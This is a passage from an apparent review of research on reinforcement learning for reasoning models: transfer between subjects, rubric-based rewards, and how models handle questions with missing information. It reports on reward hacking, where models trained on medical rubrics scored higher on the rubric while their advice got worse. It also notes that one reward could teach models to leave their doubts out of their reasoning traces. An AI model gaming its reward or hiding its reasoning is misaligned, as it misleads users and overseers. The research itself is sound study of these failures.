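| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| Each subject alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |

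Each of the three training orders that put mathematics before science led to better results in both subjects than any of the three that put science before mathematics. The same was true when the researchers replaced the knights-and-knaves puzzles with their collection of other puzzles. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be chance, even though they don't report repeated runs of each order.

Science scores fall when mathematics training comes later because the model forgets. In the worst case, it scored 27 percent on a test where guessing gives about 25. But forgetting can't explain why mathematics scores were also lower in the two orders where mathematics came last, or why the model trained on logic last, after science and mathematics, scored only 63.8 percent on logic. In these runs, earlier training seems to have made later learning harder.

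Yang and colleagues don't have an explanation for this. The multiple-choice science questions may have encouraged habits that didn't suit the other subjects, such as answering with a letter, but nobody has tested this.

Mixed training gave the best results for science and logic, but not for mathematics. It has an obvious advantage because every subject appears until the end of training, and the model loses reward if it gets worse at any of them. Its apparent 7-point improvement over training on logic alone is less certain, because the logic-only model's scores in the final evaluation and the training logs differ by almost 10 points.

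Training on a mixture of subjects can weaken a model in subjects outside the mixture. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics and puzzles together, its average programming score fell from 67.5 to 44.9 percent. Training on mathematics alone lowered the score only to 64.2 percent, and training on puzzles alone raised it to 71.4. When the researchers added code to the mixture, the programming score rose to about 74 percent (calculated from their published averages), and the overall average was the highest of any mixture. However, the model averaged 49.7 percent on puzzles, compared with 62.0 after training on puzzles alone.

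### Recipes that cover many domains

Companies now routinely train reasoning models on several domains but often don't publish the proportions. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) give them for a 15-billion-parameter model in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained it on 40 percent mathematics, 25 percent code, 15 percent logic puzzles, 10 percent instruction following and 10 percent function calling, in which the model has to call a software tool with the right inputs. A program checked every answer.

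Keeping to those proportions takes some care, because the model finishes short tasks sooner and they crowd out the long ones. Early in training, function calling made up 20.5 percent of completed responses, twice its target, and logic only 5.7 percent. The researchers' sampler corrects this by multiplying each domain's target share by

adjustment = target share ÷ actual share

It limits the adjustment to between 0.1 and 10 and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For logic, the adjustment at that point would be 15 ÷ 5.7, or about 2.6. By step 250, the actual shares matched the targets almost exactly.

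The starting model had been trained on written reasoning traces but not with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 73.3 to 78.3 percent on AIME 2025 and from 61.4 to 70.8 on LiveCodeBench. Its scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by only about 1 point each. These two tests come closest to measuring domains left out of training, and they show little transfer and no forgetting. Training on only mathematics and code gave nearly the same GPQA score, 69.1 compared with 69.8 for the full mixture. Covering five checkable domains therefore did little for subjects outside them. The researchers didn't test ambiguous or open-ended requests.

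Chen, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) found more forgetting when they trained a search agent, a model that looks things up before answering. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, they report that reinforcement learning on search tasks alone lowered 15 of 18 scores on general tests. They then trained separate expert models in mathematics, code, logic and science. In a second stage, the agent continued its search training while also answering questions from those four subjects, and the matching expert model rated each token by how likely it would have been to write that token. Afterwards, 14 of the 18 scores were higher than the original model's.

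Ordinary mixed reinforcement learning on the same data worked much worse. It scored 35.2 percent on BBEH Mini, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 47.9 for the version with experts and 40.2 for the original model. The experts' training sources included GPQA and AIME problems, so gains on those benchmarks may partly come from familiar questions.

The results most relevant to professional work come from two sets of difficult legal and financial questions, which a judge model grades using criteria written by experts. The version with experts gained 0.5 points on the legal questions and 1.0 on the financial ones, while mixed reinforcement learning lost 3 and 4 points respectively. Better scores in mathematics, code, logic and science brought almost no improvement on either set.

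### Grading answers with written criteria

Developers can also train directly on open-ended work by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A judge model checks which criteria a response meets, and usually

reward = total weight of criteria met ÷ total weight of positive criteria

Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights. This allows training on tasks such as medical advice and research planning, which have no single correct answer.

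*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of whether the gains from training carry over to a new subject. The researchers used language models to extract research goals and ten criteria per goal from published papers, then trained separate models to write plans of up to 750 words for machine learning, medicine and a mix of quantitative sciences. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. The medical model's score rose by a relative 15 percent on machine-learning goals and 17.5 percent on goals from the quantitative sciences, where it scored higher than the model trained on those sciences.

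This is evidence of transfer between subjects, but the task was always to write a research plan. The scores also came from three language models, and in a separate comparison their majority verdicts agreed only modestly with experts' preferences (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Experts in that comparison preferred the machine-learning model's plans to the starting model's 70 percent of the time. They found the new plans sounder but less feasible, and somewhat less clear about what to do.

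Training for too long made results worse. After about 120 steps, the training grader's scores kept rising, but a stronger model's scores began to diverge from them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a similar comparison to test for this problem, known as reward hacking. A constant bias would make a judge score every version too high or too low, but it couldn't make one judge's scores rise while another's fall.

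The most worrying example comes from medical training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 percent. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the response gets the main decision right for the patient, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

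The researchers blame the way the reward adds up separate criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria, a response that misses only the advice to call an ambulance still earns 0.9. The model can make up for that omission with easy additions, and its responses became four times as long. Shortening them by 42 percent raised the score on the physicians' criteria only slightly, to 27.1. Grouping related criteria without changing their wording, and giving credit only when a response met the whole group, raised it to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding clauses that cancel a group's credit for serious failures brought it to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

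Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same reversal. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The researchers attribute this to rubrics that leave out important qualities such as relevance and conciseness. Both explanations could be right. But the damage isn't universal. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the corresponding scores rose by 16 points for writing, though they fell by 11 for science and 7 for dialogue.

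These reversals weaken other evidence of transfer, because researchers often measure transfer with rubrics too. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that three models trained on everyday chat improved on a test of 1,000 health conversations. But that test scores responses against physician-written rubrics, and in the medical experiment a rubric score rose while the advice got worse.

Tests with answer keys or checkable instructions avoid this problem, and their results are modest. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on science rubrics raised a model's GPQA score from 33.5 to 38.8 percent. The GPQA format was new to the model, but the questions were still about science. In *Autorubric* (2026), rubric training on complex instructions produced a gain on IFEval that was not statistically significant. Medical rubric training lowered Qwen3-4B's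 score on the medical exam MedQA from 65.2 to 62.6.

Rubrics could reward clarifying questions, but these experiments didn't measure whether training makes models ask them more often. One medical test prompt was just "My baby has a fever", with no age or temperature. The model trained with the ordinary rubric reward replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers tested only single replies and left conversations with follow-up questions to later work.

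## Tests with missing information

The most direct way to test how a model handles an incomplete request is to take a question it can solve, remove a fact that the answer depends on, and check whether it detects the gap. Researchers ran many such tests in 2025 and 2026, and most of the reasoning models gave definite answers far too often, even when they identified missing information in their reasoning traces. Whether reinforcement learning causes this is much less certain, because the best-known comparison used models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning.

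### Removing a fact

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, altered problems from two mathematics benchmarks by deleting either a needed fact or the question itself. One of their examples, slightly reworded, looks like this:

| Version | Problem | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute. How fast is that in inches per second? | 4 inches per second |
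| Missing fact | A bicycle is moving. How fast is it going in inches per second? | Ask for the speed |
| Missing goal | A bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute. | Ask what the person wants to know |

Tests need the complete version of each problem as a control. If a model can't convert feet to inches, its failure on the incomplete version is weak evidence about how it handles missing information. A model that responded to everything with a question would also get a perfect score if it were tested only on incomplete problems. Researchers therefore usually report both abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and accuracy on answerable ones.

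The amount of text a test removes also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final sentence of GSM8K questions, which leaves something like "How many apples are left?" OpenAI's o1 abstained on 95 percent of these. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted a single number from GSM8K questions, and o1 abstained on only 56 percent. A missing number is much easier to overlook, so scores from different tests are not comparable.

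### The AbstentionBench comparison

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It covers six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal views, the context lacks a needed fact, or the user's intention is unclear. The researchers tested 20 models.

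Their main finding was that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. The table shows the relevant models' average scores across the datasets, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention recall, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before RLVR | 74 | 53 |
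| Tülu 3 8B, after RLVR | 75 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before RLVR | 79 | 67 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after RLVR | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |

The 24 percent is the average fall in recall for the first two pairs, which fell by 20 and 28 percentage points. The average relative fall is about 35 percent. But the developers of both reasoning models used SFT on written reasoning traces, so the comparison adds to the evidence that this kind of SFT can make a model worse at other things and provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

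The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage, RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions, lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that clear-cut rewards teach models to handle uncertain questions badly. This is plausible, but a drop of 1 or 2 points is weak support for it. The RLVR stage also left accuracy almost unchanged, so it may have been too light to show the effects of much heavier training, such as that of DeepSeek-R1. Recall on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

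OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, yet its recall was only 3 points below GPT-4o's and equal to Llama 3.3's. This doesn't show that the training was harmless, because o1 and GPT-4o aren't a matched pair.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long a model could reason. When they raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose on mathematics and science questions, but its abstention stayed level on one set and fell on another. For o1, abstention recall on altered GPQA questions was 63 percent at low effort, 78 at medium and 60 at high, and it barely changed on two mathematics sets.

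Errors by the judge, a small Llama model that classified each response as abstaining or not, could exaggerate the fall in abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, but the labeled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, and none of them concerned the mathematics and science questions. It could be less accurate on the reasoning models' answers.

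The other is the length limit. The researchers cut off reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and made the model answer. For s1.1, they inserted "Final Answer:", which encourages a definite answer from a model that might have been about to ask for more information.

However, Fan and colleagues found a similar drop without such a tight length limit. On their GSM8K questions with one number missing, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct abstained 44 percent of the time, while s1.1, which is built on it, abstained 16 percent of the time. Responses from s1.1 averaged about 5,000 tokens. The length limit may have made the drop on AbstentionBench larger, but can't fully explain it.

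### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

One AbstentionBench question is about how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 meters above the ground. The altered version omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base but still offers four possible answers. Early in its trace, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing. It then tried a length of 5 meters, considered other lengths, worked backwards from the options, and wrote that it was going in circles. It gave a final answer of 6√2 meters per second without mentioning the missing information.

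Fan and colleagues measured how common this is. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K questions, with response lengths in tokens.

| Model | Length, complete question | Length, one number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
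| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The two models without reasoning training wrote about as much for incomplete questions as for complete ones. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, and all of them except o1 abstained less often. The difference between o1 and o3-mini, both from OpenAI, is a reason not to treat reasoning models as one group.

The researchers then had GPT-4o check each step of the traces for doubts about whether the question was solvable. It found such doubts in 95.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's traces, but R1 abstained on only 16.5 percent of the questions.

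A long trace gives a judge many chances to wrongly flag a step as expressing doubt. R1's traces averaged 54 steps on these questions. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 percent of steps, it would flag at least one step in 94 percent of traces. The first flagged step would be around the sixteenth on average, but in R1's traces it was around the second, so most of these early doubts are probably real.

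These expressions of doubt may still be partly routine. A model that often writes "maybe I missed something" will sometimes do so when information really is missing. When Kirichenko and colleagues had their judge read the traces as well as the final answers, it found more abstention on unanswerable questions but also on answerable ones, particularly for s1.1.

In a stricter test, Huang, Qin and colleagues examined cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus had failed to ask for a missing fact. The models recognized a need to ask in 19 to 28 percent of the reasoning traces. One of these traces included the sentence "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer" and a draft of the question, but the model answered anyway. In about three-quarters of the traces, the models handled the gap in another way, such as by assuming a value. Noticing that a number is missing is evidently a separate step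 from concluding that one should ask for it, and models do the first much more often.

Models failed differently on problems with a missing goal. In more than 90 percent of the failed traces, the model made up a question to answer. In the bicycle problem, for example, it might convert the speed to miles per hour.

When given only a problem with a missing fact, the five reasoning models in this study asked for information 19 to 34 percent of the time. When the prompt said they could ask, the rate rose to between 44 and 56 percent, but they still failed to ask about roughly half of the incomplete problems. They asked about complete problems at most 8 percent of the time, so the increase wasn't just a general tendency to ask questions.

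### Working out what is missing

A useful response to an incomplete problem also has to identify which fact is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack exactly one fact. The model has to pick the question that would supply it from a list. In the logic problems, the model receives rules about an imaginary person, such as that Alice is stubborn if she is jittery and strange. It then has to choose which of her other traits to ask about to determine whether some claim about her is true.

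The best models of early 2025 scored above 90 percent on school mathematics but no more than 50 percent on logic and planning. A simple search program that explored up to ten steps solved 99.8 percent of the logic problems.

Li, Kim and Wang also tested whether the models failed because they couldn't do the underlying reasoning. They kept only the problems for which a model could solve a complete version, and the logic scores hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the filter removed almost no logic problems, and none of the 1,150 for one Gemini model. The complete problems have true-or-false answers, which a model can guess, and solving one of several versions was enough to pass the filter.

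*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to problems that lack up to four facts and tried it on newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Suppose the model has to identify an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Three facts are enough to tell them all apart: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. Asking about gills first would be enough if the animal is the shark, since only the shark has them, but the model can't count on that.

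The newer models almost always recognized that incomplete logic problems were missing something. When asked how many facts were missing, they answered "none" only 0.6 percent of the time. However, models could infer from the question that something might be missing, and a model that called every problem incomplete would also do well on this measure.

The models were much worse at judging how much was missing. Their accuracy was below 50 percent for problems that lacked two or more facts, and when two were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to choose the missing facts, no model found the exact set for more than 40 percent of problems missing two facts, or 20 percent of those missing three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little.

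The models answered correctly once they had all the missing values, so these failures don't come from an inability to solve the completed problems. In conversations where they could ask one question at a time, they often stopped asking too early. Models that asked an unhelpful first question but asked for a relevant fact in their second gathered enough information almost as often as those that started well, usually within 5 percentage points.

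The models solved the multi-fact version of QuestBench's school mathematics problems so reliably that Huang, Zhang and colleagues had to build a harder one. The main difficulty seems to have shifted since the 2025 tests from noticing that information is missing to working out how much is missing. But in the 2025 tests where models had the most trouble noticing, the prompts didn't mention that information might be missing, so some of the apparent progress may come from the difference in prompts. The 2026 study also doesn't compare models before and after reasoning training, so it shows where newer models score low but not why.

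### Matched models and a human baseline

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison than AbstentionBench's, testing reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They took questions from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench's school mathematics problems, and used complete versions of the QuestBench problems as controls. In every prompt, they warned the model that information might be missing and told it to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it found a gap.

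Even with this warning, the reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned models did better on the unanswerable questions overall, though this result came from only four of the six pairs. The researchers conclude that reasoning training causes the difference.

Their comparison makes this more likely but doesn't prove it. The two versions in a pair can differ in more than reasoning training. Also, the main statistical test compares the gap between answering and abstaining, which would widen even if reasoning training improved a model's answers and left its abstention unchanged.

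The researchers also tested people, which most studies of abstention don't do. They recruited 126 participants online and analyzed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged whether each of six questions, drawn from a pool of 24, was "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

Human participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, although they were better at recognizing answerable ones, especially in mathematics. They spent about as long on both kinds. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants. The models' reasoning traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and probably somewhat longer.

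The human advantage comes partly from the set-up. Participants had seen an example of each kind of question and answered by pressing one of two buttons, so guessing would have been right half the time. The models wrote free responses, which a judge then classified. The researchers also removed a third of the participants for inattention. The experiment is a useful reference point, but it doesn't measure how often someone would notice a missing number in an email.

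When people did answer an unanswerable question, they often relied on an assumption from their own lives. For example, someone asked who the prime minister is might name the leader of their own country. The models more often estimated a missing number and calculated with it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the first sentence in each trace that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, this sentence came within about the first quarter of the trace, but the models kept reasoning despite the instruction to stop. The exact position is uncertain because the judge that labeled the sentences had a balanced accuracy of 87 percent (the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't). The result still agrees with the early doubts in DeepSeek-R1's traces.

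### A reward for stopping

If the useful part of a trace ends when it identifies the gap, training could penalize whatever comes after. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models using GRPO and this reward:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × excess

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. The excess is the share of the trace that follows the first mention of missing information:

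excess = (sentences in the trace − position of the first sentence that mentions the gap) ÷ sentences in the trace

If the trace never mentions a gap, the excess is 0. The invented examples below illustrate this with a question that lacks a needed fact.

| Trace | Final response | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, ends at 12 | Abstains | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, ends at 40 | Abstains | 0.75 | 0.63 |
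| Never mentions the gap | Gives an answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, ends at 40 | Gives an answer | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Abstaining promptly gets the highest reward, as intended. But the last two rows show that a model that guesses anyway gets a higher reward if its trace doesn't mention the missing information, so training could teach it to leave out its doubts. The researchers found that the first mention stayed in about the same place in the three smallest models and moved earlier in the fourth, which suggests that this wasn't a major problem here.

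About 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable. After training, abstention improved by 14.7 percent on average. (Elsewhere the researchers report a gain of 17.5 percentage points, which may be the average for all the rewards they tested.) Reasoning traces were 44 percent shorter, and average accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

They compared this reward with two simpler ones. One gave credit only for a correct response, including a correct abstention, and the other also subtracted a penalty for length. The table shows the results on AbstentionBench for the three smallest models, in percent.

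| Reward | Abstention, false-premise and subjective | Abstention, other | Accuracy, false-premise and subjective sets | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46 | 69 | 64 | 72 |
| Stopping reward | 61 | 77 | 66 | 72 |
| Correctness only | 73 | 85 | 56 | 69 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 73 | 84 | 57 | 64 |

Both simpler rewards increased abstention more than the stopping reward did, so penalizing extra reasoning isn't what taught the models to abstain. It probably mattered more that training included unanswerable questions and rewarded abstaining on them, which ordinary mathematics training doesn't do. The stopping reward preserved accuracy better on these questions and roughly halved the length of traces on unanswerable ones, while the correctness reward barely shortened them.

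Accuracy may have fallen by more than the averages suggest. Partway through training with the stopping reward, three of the models answered between 92 and 95 percent of complete school problems correctly. At the end of training, the figures are between 72 and 76 percent. Either the longer training lowered accuracy or the two sets of figures come from different tests. In a separate check, the trained Qwen model declined to answer 18 percent of answerable questions.

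### A habit or a missing ability

For simple gaps, the evidence mostly suggests that models fail to ask for missing information out of habit, and that training can change this. Models often identify the missing number in their reasoning traces, and a sentence permitting them to ask for it can double how often they do. Training can also quickly make the behavior worse. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small instruction-tuned model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, it wrote longer responses to GSM8K questions and abstained less often when a number was missing.

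Huang, Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write about 10,800 training examples, some with correct solutions and some with requests for missing information. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one on the final responses alone and the other on R1's reasoning traces as well. The table compares the two copies' results, in percent, on problems based on MATH500 with those of Alibaba's own reasoning model built on the same base.

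| Model | Asked, missing fact | Asked, missing goal | Asked, complete | Solved, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on responses only | 78.4 | 94.9 | 4.1 | 73.4 |
| Trained on traces and responses | 57.4 | 62.8 | 1.2 | 80.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 51.6 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 |

Including the traces made the model better at solving complete problems but much less likely to ask about incomplete ones. Since the two copies had the same base model and the same problems, this is good evidence that learning to write long traces can itself discourage asking, though again only for SFT. The result fits Cheng and colleagues' theory that a model keeps the strategies its training demonstrates or rewards and loses others.

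Habit is a poor explanation for the results on the harder logic problems. A model that reports missing information but can't identify which two facts it needs must get better at reasoning, or at least practice a different kind of reasoning. Asking more often would only produce more unhelpful questions.

None of these experiments shows whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of ambiguity. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained and tested on different questions from the same two benchmarks. One of them, AbstentionBench, includes false premises and subjective questions, so the gains on those may not show transfer. Huang, Qin and colleagues used one procedure to create the incomplete problems for both training and testing, so a model could improve partly by learning to recognize how the procedure alters problems. A better test would train a model only on problems with missing numbers, then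 test it on a different kind of ambiguity, such as a question about the population of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state.

AbstentionBench includes moral choices with no generally accepted answer and counts a definite answer to them as a mistake. Even successful transfer could therefore be unwelcome for dilemmas that call for a recommendation, like the one about the library and the bus route.

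## What reasoning traces show on ill-structured problems

A reasoning trace can contain things the final answer leaves out, as when a model notices that a number is missing but answers anyway. Traces can also show how a model approaches a case analysis or a dilemma, which may have no answer key. The main study of this kind is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which Li and colleagues (not the group that trained models on logic puzzles and mathematics) published in November 2025 and revised heavily a year later. The first version became known for claiming that models narrow their reasoning as problems become less structured. The revision found that people do this too, and more strongly than models.

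### Labeling a trace

The researchers compiled 28 elements of reasoning from work in psychology. Four are general qualities, such as logical coherence. Five concern control of one's own thinking, including managing goals, evaluating progress, and judging what one knows and can do (self-awareness). Seven are ways of organizing information, for example by cause or by rank. The other twelve are operations, such as verifying a step or working from known facts toward the goal ("forward chaining").

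A language model scored about 192,000 traces for each element, giving 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Most of the traces came from 16 open text models working on about 10,600 problems, which the researchers sorted by Jonassen's types. Only 539 of these problems are ill-structured.

To compare the models with people, the researchers wrote 30 problems that require no expertise: ten story problems, ten diagnosis problems and ten case analyses. They collected 1,346 usable recordings of 236 people thinking aloud, and had 15 models solve each problem once.

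In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person and active on social media, and the solver has to work out what is happening and suggest what to do. A participant and Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, both concluded that the friends have different communication styles. The participant explained why quick replies felt reassuring, planned an honest but calm conversation, and considered what to do if the hurt continued. The model referred to "the user", broke the situation into parts and listed possible diagnoses. The task partly explains this difference, because the participant could imagine having this friend while the model was answering someone else's question.

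The model's trace had 744 words and the participant's had 285. Longer traces tend to contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted the scores:

adjusted score = score × log(368) ÷ log(words in the trace)

The median trace had 368 words. With this adjustment, a score of 2 becomes about 1.79 in the model's trace and 2.09 in the participant's.

### Accuracy and structure

Accuracy does not fall steadily from well-structured to ill-structured problems, as we would expect if lack of structure alone made models brittle. The table shows average accuracy in percent, calculated from the published results with equal weight for each problem type.

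| Model | Well-structured | Intermediate | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 62.4 | 51.7 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 76.2 | 84.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.0 | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.7 | 21.1 | 32.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.2 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 48.5 | 10.3 | 10.2 |

Dilemmas account for the partial recovery. The models averaged 69.8 percent on them, compared with 55.6 on case analyses and 47.2 on design problems. But accuracy means something different for dilemmas. A judge model compares each response with a reference, and where no true answer exists, the reference is another model's response (Claude Sonnet 4.5's, in the first version of the study). Qwen3-32B scored 94.5 percent on dilemmas because the judge nearly always rated its responses at least as good as the references. That score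 doesn't show that the model resolved the dilemmas, and it isn't comparable with a score on algebra.

Comparing models on the same problems is safer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B did well on problems at every level of structure, while the smallest models did very badly on problems with no fixed procedure.

The last two rows also allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its accuracy rose by 4 points on well-structured problems and barely changed on ill-structured ones. The extra training neither transferred to ill-structured problems nor caused forgetting, although accuracy that started at 10 percent had little room to fall.

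Another pair of models suggests that specializing in mathematics may weaken performance on ill-structured problems. DeepSeek distilled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the same teacher. The Qwen model did 10 points better than the Llama model on well-structured problems and 15 points worse on ill-structured ones. It began as a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, while the Llama model began as a general model. This evidence is only suggestive because the two starting models differ in many other ways.

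### Fewer elements, or less distinct ones

Narrowing occurs in people as well as models. On the 30 shared problems, people's traces contained 41 percent fewer elements in case analyses than in story problems, and models' traces contained 26 percent fewer.

The range of reasoning may not be narrowing at all, since those percentages count only elements with a score of 2. When partly present elements count too, 16 of the 28 scores rise for models and 20 rise for people, and the total rises in both groups. A case analysis seems to involve more kinds of reasoning than a story problem, but each appears less distinctly.

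The clearer differences are in particular elements. The table shows how adjusted scores changed from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evaluation of progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification of steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |
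| Abstraction | +0.48 | +0.50 |

On case analyses, people tracked their goals and limits slightly more, while models did so less. Models also cut back much more on checking. Li and colleagues conclude that models monitor their reasoning mainly where an answer can be recomputed, which they say is consistent with habits learned from verifiable rewards. Training on such rewards is a reasonable guess at the cause, but the experiment doesn't compare models before and after that training.

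The size of the fall also depends on where models started. Overall, they verified much more than people, with an average score of 0.67 compared with 0.41. If scores on diagnosis problems lie between those on the other two types, the published averages imply that both groups score about 0.3 for verification on case analyses. So models' verification seems to fall from a higher level than people's to about the same level. On the same assumption, models would still score higher than people for goal management, at about 1.0 compared with 0.8, and clearly lower only for self-awareness.

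All of these comparisons rest on ten story problems and ten case analyses. The study has a median of 45 recordings per problem, so it measures quite well how people talk about these cases, but another ten cases could give different results.

### What changed from the first version

The first version reported that the average share of elements present fell from 0.37 on well-structured problems to 0.28 on ill-structured ones, and said models narrowed to rigid, sequential processing. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* said models shift into "autopilot" when tasks get messy, while people switch flexibly between strategies.

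The human evidence consisted of 54 recordings from 18 people, and the comparison between people and models used only 30 labeled traces from each. Annotators found strong self-awareness in 49 percent of the human traces and 19 percent of the model traces, and strong abstraction in 54 percent of the human traces and 36 percent of the model traces. No one compared how people's reasoning changed between well-structured and ill-structured problems, so it was unknown whether the fall in models was unusual.

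The revision added that comparison, and the scores for the elements in people's traces fell further. The revision also reversed the finding on abstraction, which now scores 0.79 in models' traces and 0.49 in people's. After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements appear more often in models' traces. Self-awareness is still more common in people's traces, but by only 7.5 percent.

The evidence supports only a weaker form of the claim that models start solving a problem before they have understood it. Forward chaining was the first element in 45 percent of the models' traces on diagnosis problems, whereas the pattern most associated with success starts with selective attention (picking out the relevant details). But the evidence for this contrast comes from algorithmic and diagnosis problems, and in case analyses selective attention was among the first elements of the typical model trace.

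### Failures that read well

People's reasoning was usually less coherent when they failed. Logical coherence scored 1.81 in their successful traces and 1.02 in their failed ones. In models' traces, it scored 1.94 for successes and only 0.18 lower for failures. A reader would therefore get little warning of a poor conclusion from the coherence of a model's case analysis.

Part of this may be a habit of style. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made traces on school mathematics problems more coherent between steps, but notes that this doesn't guarantee that the whole solution is valid. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested how well a model could continue real students' spoken reasoning, and describes the results as overly coherent, verbose and confident.

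The gap in coherence could come partly from comparing rough speech with fluent text. Participants who get stuck may trail off or give up, which a transcript preserves, and people also leave familiar steps unsaid. Repeating the test with written human reasoning would be useful.

The sample contains far more failed traces from humans than from models. The judge rated 836 human traces as incorrect and 507 as correct, while the published averages imply about 90 failures in 450 model traces. By this measure, the models succeeded far more often than the participants, though a judge that compares answers with a written reference may underrate spoken answers.

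Verification distinguished success from failure better than coherence did. It scored 0.79 in models' successful traces and 0.21 in their failed ones. However, this comparison combines all three problem types. Models verify less on case analyses, so if more of the failures were on those problems, the gap may reflect the type of problem more than why the models failed.

### Telling models how to proceed

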